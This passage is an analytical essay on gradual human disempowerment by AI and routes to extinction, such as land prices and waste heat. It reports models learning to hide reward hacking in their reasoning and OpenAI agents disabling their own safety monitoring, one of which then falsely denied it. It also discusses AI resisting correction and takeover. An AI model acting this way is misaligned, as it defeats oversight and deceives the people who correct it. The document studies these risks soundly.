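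If these systems were fairly well aligned, they would make some progress on alignment, and their better-aligned successors would make more. If they were too badly aligned to make progress, they might be sabotaging the research while pretending to help, which would be the familiar route to a takeover. Or they might openly care only about earning a high score. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, and that their attempts to fix it could produce either a well-aligned system or one that seeks power.

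A simple model shows how the middle could be unstable. Let x be the share of an AI system's effort that goes to things its users do not want, and suppose that each generation of systems helps to build the next, so that

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ² / c

The fault shrinks with every generation if x is below c, grows if x is above c, and stays the same only if x equals c. The table uses an invented figure of 20% for c.

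| Generation | Start at 15% | Start at 25% | Start at 15%, with 3 points of new faults each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 11% | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 6% | 49% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 100% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 4% |

The last column differs only in assuming that each generation brings 3 percentage points of new faults, perhaps because it does new kinds of work. Wasted effort then settles at about 3.7%, which is what lasting mild misalignment would look like. The safe range also shrinks, because a system that started above about 16% would now get worse. If each generation brought more than 5 points of new faults, a system would keep getting worse from any starting level.

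The argument therefore depends on whether new faults keep appearing. Davidson gives several reasons why they might. Alignment may become harder as systems become more intelligent and their work more complex. It may be very difficult to specify what a person would want after careful thought. Aligned systems may always cost more to run, and the share of the economy that goes to fixing the problem may shrink. He admits that the intermediate state could persist for these reasons, and says the idea of gradual disempowerment is most useful if it does.

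Davidson thinks people need to work on the risks of a takeover or an AI-assisted coup now, because by the time either was obvious, it might be too late to stop. He thinks most work on a gradual loss of influence can wait, because the problem would become easier to understand as it happened and people could use powerful AI to help them respond. But waiting makes sense only if people can see the problem while they still have the means to deal with it. They might not see it, because figures can improve while the problem they are meant to track gets worse, as happened with the burglary figures.

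### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit, replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to how Davidson uses the word "misalignment". By a common definition, an aligned system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if every system met that standard. He agrees with Davidson only if "aligned" means something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

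If the police department in the earlier example wants a lower figure, then the system that lengthened the form is aligned with the department. AI researchers would find no fault in the system, however many of them studied it or for how long, because the fault is in what the department wants. Davidson's two basins apply only to systems that depart from their owners' wishes, so they do not cover a system that faithfully serves a badly run institution.

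Kulveit expects AI systems in large organisations to serve the organisation instead of the people nominally in charge of it. If a government's AI serves the state in general, he says, officials will end up approving whatever it produces. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

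Davidson asks why officials would let the first of these happen when they could see it coming and change the system's goals. He also sees no reason why a system that did serve the state would ignore the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. This is persuasive for a company with one controlling shareholder, who can give a new instruction, but less so for a ministry whose rules come from a century of laws, budgets and court decisions. No single person in the ministry has the authority to change the goals, and the officials who could change parts of them have careers that depend on the current goals.

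### Asking for a warning

Like Davidson, one critic in a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that leaders could ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they were losing control. The critic argued that this alone would prevent most of the danger. Directors and ministers would ask what was likely to happen under each way of running their organisation and reject any that left them powerless. They would not need to agree with their rivals, since each would only be protecting their own position. The critic found it hard to believe that very powerful people would wait to ask until their own institutions had already deceived them.

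Kulveit answered with an imaginary conversation in which an AI adviser confirms that the country is gradually losing control and that only a massive reform of the government would help. The adviser says it cannot give advice on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are monitoring it, and offers mental health advice instead. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, so an honest adviser might be least useful on this subject.

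A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that political leaders often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson replied that the type of danger may matter, because he thinks advisers are more likely to give enough warning of human extinction than of a future that is much worse than it could have been. If so, advisers would protect better against extinction than against relative disempowerment.

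A warning is also of little use to people who would lose to a competitor by acting on it. Another participant in the forum discussion imagined two teams of people and AI systems competing for power. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but requires that its human members stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives, so Team A wins, and its human members lose control.

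The critic replied with a rough calculation. Suppose a careless company and a careful one are evenly matched, except that one has a random lead of up to three months, and the winner takes everything. If researchers have already solved alignment, the careful company's AI can compete just as hard as its rival's while leaving people to decide what to do with the winnings. This puts the company at almost no disadvantage, so it wins about half of the time. If alignment is unsolved, the careful company might work on it for a month, with a 50% chance of success. To win despite the delay, it must have started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases, so its chance of winning with a safe system is about one in six.

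They disagree about whether caution sets a company back once or every year. A company that gives up 10% of its resources once still has 90% of what it would otherwise have had, however long the competition lasts, but one that falls behind by 1% every year has 37% after a century and 5% after three. A yearly loss would therefore be much more dangerous over the long periods that slow harm requires, even if nobody noticed it in any one year. Davidson's argument gives some reason to expect the loss to shrink, since better alignment research should reduce the resources needed to make systems safe.

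### What models did in 2026

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and was not used for any model that Google released.

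According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less often.

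If the 26% increase reflects the number of actual hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away, just as someone who read only the police figures would have been misled in the burglary example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google noticed the problem because it had another way to detect hacking, but nobody has a second measure for many social harms, such as a slow loss of independent judgement.

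Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Slow harm requires roughly this combination. But the tests cover one model at one time, and its successor may behave better or worse.

If reward hacking tended to grow into the influence-seeking that Christiano also warns about, mild misalignment would not stay mild for long. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce an earlier experiment on this question with openly available models. The models consistently learned to hack, and then showed severe misalignment in some tests but little or none in others. The results do not establish whether small faults generally grow or stay small.

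In the same experiment, the model also produced misleading reasoning when the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model. It learned to hack while writing as if it were solving the problem. Developers may therefore lose this warning sign even if they never penalise a model for mentioning its shortcuts.

OpenAI's disclosures show how hard it can be to decide whether misalignment is mild. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

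An agent that disables a monitor to finish a task may have no interest in power, but it still makes correction harder. Systems that sabotage correction don't count as mildly misaligned, and OpenAI could not say with confidence whether these agents had done so. However, OpenAI did find and publish these cases, which is how correction is supposed to begin. Without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, nobody can tell from 19 cases how common such behaviour is.

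### Conflict and backlash

People can also respond to harm by organising against it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave this out. He objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the risks worse. In both, lost jobs lead to lost influence, which leads to more lost jobs, while the public mostly watches. In terms of the earlier damage-and-repair model, these accounts explain why repair might weaken but omit the possibility that angry people would repair more.

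Jedlička expects conflict over AI. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots between 1830 and 1834. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than those workers were. American screenwriters have already gone on strike, partly over AI, and demanded rules to protect them. People also tend to resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom, and an AI system that watches them or tells them what to do could provoke that reaction.

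The resistance would meet opposition. Jedlička imagines people who have lost their jobs or their independence facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who work for AI companies or otherwise depend on them. The public's response may depend more on whom people blame for the lay-offs than on what caused the lay-offs, so people might organise against AI before it had done much harm, or blame something else for serious harm that AI had caused.

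Jedlička calls one possible outcome a "social singularity". In technological forecasting, a singularity is a point at which AI progress causes a sudden break with the past. A social singularity is a sudden change in society that happens because people expect such a point to arrive. Fear of advanced AI could lead them to restrict it before anyone builds it, making the prediction self-defeating. He does not claim that this will happen, and allows that people may ignore the warnings.

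His examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and both looms and threshing machines became standard. A failed revolt can also strengthen the people it was aimed at. Jedlička thinks suppression could delay change for decades or permanently fix a society's path, so conflict might make the loss of influence more permanent instead of preventing it.

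His criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is also somewhat too strong, because they do consider revolt but expect AI-assisted security forces to prevent it. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since once employers can do without human workers, strikes no longer put much pressure on them.

Suppose that a movement to limit AI starts with 1% of voters and doubles every five years. It reaches half of them after about 28 years. If the essential work that only people can do shrinks by 5% a year, strikers will by then have 24% of their original leverage, compared with 57% if it shrinks by 2% a year. These rates are invented, but a slower loss of influence gives a backlash more time to grow while people still have leverage. That is a reason to doubt that small harms would add up to extinction over centuries, unless people get used to each small loss before they object to the next.

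Davidson doubts that they would get used to it so easily. He writes that radical changes in culture often happen because older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live very long lives. A reader replied that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the people who shape the culture.

### Why a response might fail

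In his case against his own position, Davidson lists reasons why powerful people might see the problem and still not solve it. He imagines hundreds of company executives, owners and officials, instead of the small group of leaders he usually has in mind, who don't expect to die and so have only weak selfish reasons to act. Some of them refuse to deal with rivals whose ideology or past behaviour they find unforgivable, even when both sides would gain.

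Checking an agreement could also be difficult. Suppose two countries agree to limit what their AI systems do, and each wants its own AI to inspect the other's. A proper inspection would require access to all the training data and code. Neither country would allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass secrets to its owner, and a country would have to inspect that AI first to trust it. Davidson suggests that jointly training one AI could avoid the problem, but in his scenario the countries don't trust each other enough to start such a project.

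Even parties that want to cooperate have to divide the benefits. Another reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that there is usually no clearly correct way to do this, so the parties may keep bargaining while the situation gets worse. The same reader imagined leaders knowingly accepting a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI systems take over. Rivals who cared more about the distant future might have to accept similar terms to avoid losing their position sooner.

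A late response might also be impossible to carry out. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who had built a collective system much more powerful than themselves would eventually be unable to undo the change, because they would have no other way of running things and the system could stop them. By then, he said, almost every actor in the world would be an AI that did not want to go back. AI systems that stopped people from reversing the change would be resisting correction, which goes beyond mild misalignment. If AI systems remained willing to step aside, the main obstacle would be the lack of people who knew how to replace them.

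Differences between countries could make mild misalignment easier or harder to correct. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He points out that the European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese government keeps tighter control over its companies and public debate. If only some countries handed over their institutions to AI, people elsewhere could learn from the results and might keep the skills to help. But a country that moved more slowly could fall behind in wealth and weapons, which would pressure it to follow.

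Davidson finds it harder to believe that people would fail to coordinate if they were going to die. He can imagine it only after many decades of cultural change, in which people came to see AI systems as superior successors or treated any warning as a personal attack. He thinks changes that large are unlikely. Coordination problems are therefore a stronger reason to expect a permanent loss of influence than to expect extinction, which the people in charge would have much stronger reasons to prevent.

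### Votes and audits in autumn 2026

Americans have begun to oppose parts of the AI industry at the ballot box. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

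Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These harms are among the easiest to correct because people who live nearby can see them and know whom to blame. The votes do not change what AI systems optimise, who controls them or how much governments depend on them. They could slow the spread of AI if enough places refused data centres and computing became more expensive, but companies may be able to build elsewhere.

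The results are better evidence about political power. Voters defeated one of the world's richest industries almost everywhere they had the chance, which would be surprising if AI money had already made local elections meaningless. They did so while most of them still had jobs and governments still needed their taxes. That fits Jedlička's expectation of a backlash, but it doesn't show that voters could do the same after losing their economic importance.

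The White House has focused on the companies. On 29 September 2026, the administration and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

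These measures address mild misalignment more directly. An outside auditor might have noticed that a penalty was teaching a model not to mention its shortcuts, and would have less reason than the developer to overlook it. The value of an audit depends largely on what the standards require, since an auditor who checks only what a company already measures will miss the same faults as the company. The companies could also abandon voluntary commitments if a competitor gained an advantage by ignoring them.

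Even a thorough audit of this kind would mainly test whether AI systems do what their developers intend. It could find and remove a fault shared by a whole family of models, and so make real progress against one version of slow harm. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that would pass such an audit. To detect the problem they describe, someone would have to check whether a ministry or a company could still overrule its AI systems, and whether it still employed enough people to manage without them.

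## Physical routes from powerlessness to extinction

People who can no longer overrule the AI systems running their companies and ministries could still live under those systems for thousands of years, provided that the systems left them enough food, water and habitable land. Powerlessness leads to extinction only through a physical cause, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people could neither stop that cause nor adapt to it.

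### An economy without people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a hypothetical "production web", a network of automated companies that ends up killing everyone, although no single person or machine is responsible.

The story begins with software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including settling quarrels between staff. Companies that use it make deals faster, so their competitors have to use it too. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most companies in this trading network have replaced all their workers and given them generous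 retirement packages.

The web of companies can now run without anything from outside it. A blackout that stopped ordinary AI systems would give people a chance to recover, but these companies build and repair their own power supply.

At first, people have little reason to object because the web sells them goods very cheaply. Courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm. The companies trade in their own digital currencies, so regulators have no records to follow. Even board members can't tell whether a company is serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, gradually run out.

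Critch retells the story twice, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks and regulators trying to keep up. In the last version, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind, and governments find they could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war. Every version ends the same way, and Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front. Closing one company would achieve little, because competition would reward another for taking its place.

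*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) covers the deaths in a single sentence, which lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes. Critch, who wrote it, considers extinction by this route likely.

Oxygen is the resource least likely to run out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's remaining coal, oil and gas at about 640,000 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Burning all of it would use up about 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The effect on breathing would be like moving a few hundred metres uphill, and the carbon dioxide would do far more harm. Pollution is easier to imagine. Factories filter their smoke largely because people complain or pass laws, and an economy run by machines might have no reason to filter out pollutants that harm people but not machines.

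Critch also describes a slow war, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to kill the other's citizens until nobody is left. He acknowledges that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace than a fast one.

One reader of the 2024 essay objected that any technology capable of causing extinction this way within a decade could also kill everyone more directly, so industry itself would not be the cause. Critch largely agreed about the next decade, but said he was also considering extinctions that finish as late as 2050. In the same exchange, he wrote that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive, "almost by definition". That claim is too strong, because wild animals have no such power over people and most species survive, though people have unintentionally wiped out many.

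### Priced out of food

Under absolute disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people could starve to death even without pollution or war if AI systems outbid them for the land that grows their food.

Suppose a hectare of farmland yields five tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $200 a tonne. An AI company then offers the owner $10,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels. If other costs stay the same, a farmer can match that rent only by selling wheat for about $2,200 a tonne. One person needs roughly 225 kilograms of wheat a year to get enough calories. The yearly cost of surviving on bread therefore rises from $45 to about $500, which is more than someone living on a dollar a day can afford.

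Someone with an income of $10,000 a year would still be safe, because the rent would have to reach about $220,000 a hectare before bread cost her entire income. But if the rent grew by 15% a year and her income by 5%, as in the earlier example of human-owned and AI-owned wealth, bread would take everything she earned after about 34 years.

AI systems could raise the price of bread worldwide only by competing with farmers for land almost everywhere, which one company could not do. If a hectare of solar panels produces 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, covering all of the world's cropland (about 1.6 billion hectares) would supply about 180 terawatts, or nine times as much energy as people use now. An economy run only to produce electricity would probably put panels in deserts first, where the sun is stronger and the land is cheaper.

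Who owns the land matters even more. If cropland rented for $10,000 a hectare per year, the total rent would be $16 trillion a year. Shared equally among eight billion people, that is $2,000 each, or four times the cost of enough bread. Growing the wheat would take less than a quarter of the cropland at five tonnes a hectare. People who owned the land could therefore outbid the AI companies for the part they needed. High rents would kill people who had neither land nor a share of the rent, which could be most of humanity if a few people or AI systems owned nearly everything.

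Ownership would protect people only while a state enforced it. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discusses how property rights could erode once AI can do most human work.

Supply chains that keep people alive might also fail. For example, a chemical company might convert its last insulin factory to make coolant for computers because the people who need insulin can no longer pay as much as the computing centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to be gradual and uneven, with some necessities becoming more expensive before they disappear. Losing fertiliser would threaten far more people than losing insulin, because much of the world's farming depends on it.

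High food prices would affect subsistence farmers least because they buy little of their food. As deaths mounted, the survivors would increasingly be people who did not depend on markets. High prices alone could not kill them, so extinction would also require someone or something to take their land.

### Waste heat

A growing machine economy could also make the planet too hot for humans. Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for, so cleaner fuels do not solve the problem.

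According to Nachtrieb and Smith, people use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 20 terawatts. Their figures also imply that the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, after reflecting 30% of what arrives. Averaged over the Earth's surface, human energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024) reach the same figure in *Waste Heat and Habitability* from a separate estimate of energy use. They compare it with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, so waste heat hardly matters today.

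A 60-fold rise in energy use, to 1,200 terawatts, would bring waste heat to about 2.4 watts per square metre. That is 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and about 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds roughly 4 watts. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple model. The heat that the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming ΔT is

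ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is today's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is the waste heat and S is the absorbed sunlight. When Q is 1% of S, the warming is 0.7 °C. The real figure would probably be higher because the model leaves out changes in ice, clouds and water vapour. Climate scientists expect doubled carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by about 3 °C once those changes are included, and 60% of that is 1.8 °C.

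A rise of 1.8 °C would not cause extinction, but Balbi and Lingam consider three more dangerous levels. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for people and most other mammals. At around 42 °C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose much of its water to space. The table shows how much energy use would have to grow to reach each level in their model, and how long that would take from today.

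| Warming | Rise in energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 60-fold | 180 | 43 | 16 |
| 6 °C | 520-fold | 275 | 66 | 24 |
| 12 °C | 1,070-fold | 307 | 73 | 27 |
| 42 °C | 4,400-fold | 369 | 88 | 32 |

At 30% annual growth, waste heat would cause less than 1 °C of warming in the first 16 years and about 41 °C more in the next 16. People who waited for clear evidence of harm would have very little time to act. At 1% annual growth, it would take more than 800 years to reach 42 °C of warming. This fits Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that growth of about 1% a year could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within 1,000 years.

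World energy use grew by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, so the first column of years shows roughly what would happen if the present trend continued. The faster rates are for an economy in which machines build more machines. Nachtrieb and Smith use a rate of 15% a year, which is how fast AI's demand for power has grown over the past five years, and calculate that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. But they apply that rate to all energy use from the start. In 2024 AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity, or about 0.05 terawatts, and starting from that amount would add about 40 years.

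Nachtrieb and Smith also give reasons why growth might slow, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. Fuel might not be a limit if AI systems mastered nuclear fusion. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater, fusing all of it would release enough energy to boil the oceans about 4,000 times.

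Solar power heats the Earth less than fusion does, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 30% as much heat as fusion for the same amount of energy. Using them instead of fusion would delay the first three levels of warming in the table by about 53 years at 2.3% growth but by less than five years at 30%. Panels on the ground could not cause the 42 °C level, because covering the whole Earth with them would warm it by only about 27 °C in this model.

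The growth could also stop or move elsewhere. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a civilisation might hold its energy use steady, block some sunlight with shades in space, or move its industry off the planet. AI systems might have their own reasons to do this, since computers are harder to cool in hot air. But many machines work at temperatures that would kill a person, so AI systems might not urgently need to act until most people had died.

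### How fast a population can disappear

Population arithmetic shows how severe any of these harms would have to be. If the population shrinks by a constant fraction d each year, the number of years it takes to fall from 8 billion to 1,000 is

n = ln(8,000,000) ÷ −ln(1 − d)

A thousand people is the top of the range that Luisa Rodriguez gave for the smallest population that could recover.

| Yearly decline | Years from 8 billion to 1,000 people | Deaths minus births in the first year |
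|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,580 | 80 million |
| 5% | 310 | 400 million |
| 10% | 150 | 800 million |
| 14.7% | 100 | 1.2 billion |
| 55% | 20 | 4.4 billion |

Even the slowest of these declines would be an enormous disaster. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die. If births stayed the same, deaths would have to more than triple for the population to fall by 1% a year. At that rate, humanity would halve within 69 years but take more than 1,500 years to fall to a thousand people.

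To bring humanity close to extinction within a century, the process would have to kill over a billion people in its first year, or start slowly and become even worse later, and neither is a small harm. Critch's dates, 2030 to 2050, would require the population to fall by more than half every year, even if the deaths were spread over all twenty years. His scenario may begin gradually, but it would end as abruptly as many takeover stories.

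A low birth rate could shrink the population without killing anyone. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. South Korea's birth rate fell below that level in 2018. If the whole world stayed at one child per woman, with 30 years to a generation, the population would fall from 8 billion to about 8 million in 300 years and to about 1,000 in 690 years, or 23 generations. Both would take somewhat longer in practice, because today's young people have yet to have their children.

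Falling birth rates are the route that best fits a small harm lasting for centuries. For instance, AI companions that people preferred to partners might reduce births, even though each person affected could have a long and pleasant life. But this leads to extinction only if nearly everyone is affected. If one person in a thousand belonged to a community that avoided such companions and grew by 1% a year, those communities would grow from 8 million people to about 158 million in 300 years, and would by then greatly outnumber everyone else.

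Famine or disease also may not reduce a population at a constant rate. When half the people have died, the survivors have twice as much land each and live further apart, so hunger and infection may ease. The rate would stay constant only if something offset this relief, for example if machines took over every field that people abandoned.

If only 1,000 people were left, humanity would not yet be extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out. The last people might live for decades after the last birth, and some technology might still allow them to have children.

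### Why killing everyone is hard

In a 2025 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that studies national security, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. The report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change.

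The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Vermeer thinks people would also survive if ordinary climate change accelerated, if necessary by moving towards the poles. The team could not rule out extinction through disease or a more extreme, deliberate heating of the planet, but the AI would have to overcome major obstacles in both cases. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

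According to Vermeer, an AI system could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept operating after society collapsed. The last condition is necessary because some people would survive the initial attack, and the AI would have to continue until they were dead too.

This is a serious objection to the idea that indifferent AI could cause extinction, since an indifferent system would lack the first of the four. In Critch's story, however, people have already supplied the other three or made them unnecessary. The automated companies control most physical industry and can operate without people. They don't need to deceive anyone about a plot, because customers are happy to buy from them. RAND's team asked whether an AI could succeed in an attempt to kill everyone, not whether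 a growing machine economy could do so as a side effect.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the report, argues that an AI that had taken control could spend as long as it liked reaching scattered survivors, so dispersal would protect them less than it does against a single disaster. But the AI would use that time to kill survivors only if it wanted them dead, and if it were indifferent, they could use the time as well.

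Whether small, isolated human groups survive in the long run depends on whether they can resettle empty land. Suppose 800 groups remain, and half of all groups die out each century. If nobody founds new ones, fewer than one group will be left on average after a thousand years. If every surviving group founds one new group each century, the 400 new groups will replace the 400 that died out, and the total will stay at about 800. An AI economy could therefore lead to extinction without killing anyone directly, by fencing off or building on each valley after its last inhabitants had gone.

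Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks. *Extinction of the human species* mentions cataclysms in the distant past that might wipe out humans if they happened today. People survived ice ages and plagues, but they have never lived beside a competitor that could use almost any land they needed.

### Which routes could reach the last survivors

High food prices could kill billions of people who buy their food, but they would probably not cause extinction, because they would not affect a fishing village that feeds itself on a coast nobody else wants. The loss of medicines and fertiliser would probably not cause extinction either.

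Most pollution and water shortages would also spare some places. Smoke and chemicals are usually most concentrated near their source, and an economy that drained one continent's rivers might not need another's. A pollutant could kill everyone only if it spread worldwide, lasted for generations and remained deadly even at low concentrations. An indifferent economy might release such a substance by accident, but this would take bad luck as well as carelessness.

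AI-assisted states at war would have reason to stop once one side could no longer fight, and people far from both sides would not be targets. For Critch's slow war to cause extinction, the robots would have to keep killing after everyone who had sent them was dead, and also hunt down people who had never taken part. That comes close to the deliberate pursuit that RAND's team thought necessary.

Unlimited industrial growth is different because it leaves people nowhere to go. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks that if AI systems held all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this growth. The machines might boil the oceans or take apart the living world for its energy and materials. Greenblatt describes the aftermath of a takeover, but the physical process would be the same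 if people had handed over control gradually. Not every AI system would have to pursue growth, because those that did would expand unless the others stopped them.

This route needs no hostility and could reach a village that high prices and distant wars had spared. But the machine economy would have to maintain itself without people and increase its energy use hundreds or thousands of times over. That growth would have to happen on Earth, although space offers far more sunlight and room. If the economy stopped at ten times today's energy use, it might take most of the world's farmland and cause a terrible famine, but its waste heat would warm the planet by only about a tenth of a degree in Balbi and Lingam's model.

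The routes could also work in sequence. High prices might kill most people in cities, and industry might then spread over the land of the few million who remained. Each stage would make the next easier, since a small, scattered population could do less to resist and would have fewer places to retreat to.

Even on a planet too hot for crops, people could in principle survive in cooled shelters and grow food under artificial light. Greenblatt points out that an AI system could destroy the biosphere and still keep people alive this way. But people could not build and power such shelters for long if whatever controlled the planet's energy opposed it, so their survival would depend on whether the AI systems were willing to spend the resources.

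## What it would cost an indifferent system to spare people

A machine economy that was taking over farmland or overheating the planet could still keep people alive by giving up some growth. Whether it would depends on how much growth it had to give up, and on whether any of its goals made keeping people alive worth that loss. Most writing on the question assumes AI systems have already taken over. Some of the arguments change if power is still divided among many companies, governments and AI systems.

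### Why indifference could kill

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a powerful AI system that did not care about people would destroy them. He argues that the system could mine asteroids and use the Earth as well. Even though space holds far more energy, it would use the Earth's energy as long as it got more out than it put in. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze even if no machine ever touched it.

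People could also get in the way. After building one superintelligent system, they might build another that could be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after cars arrived. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around, but an indifferent system would have no such reason to keep people.

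Living things contain very little energy compared with the Sun's output. Soares recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of the Earth's sunlight. A system that had surrounded the Sun would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second, but it would still burn living things for energy if it had no reason to refuse a small gain.

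Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, made this point in 2024 with an analogy. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI system that left a gap for it in a Dyson sphere would give up that share of the light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to.

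### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano replied in the first comment on Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing people would give an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, even a short delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of the system's reach, but they are a minuscule share of the total.

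A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI system cared about people even that much, it would spare them, but a tiny preference for people to be dead would be enough for it to kill them.

Christiano thinks there are many ways for a mind to come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, because preferences form messily. He still thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks those deaths are less likely to come from complete indifference than from war between AI systems, from weaker systems that kill people to win, or from systems with goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

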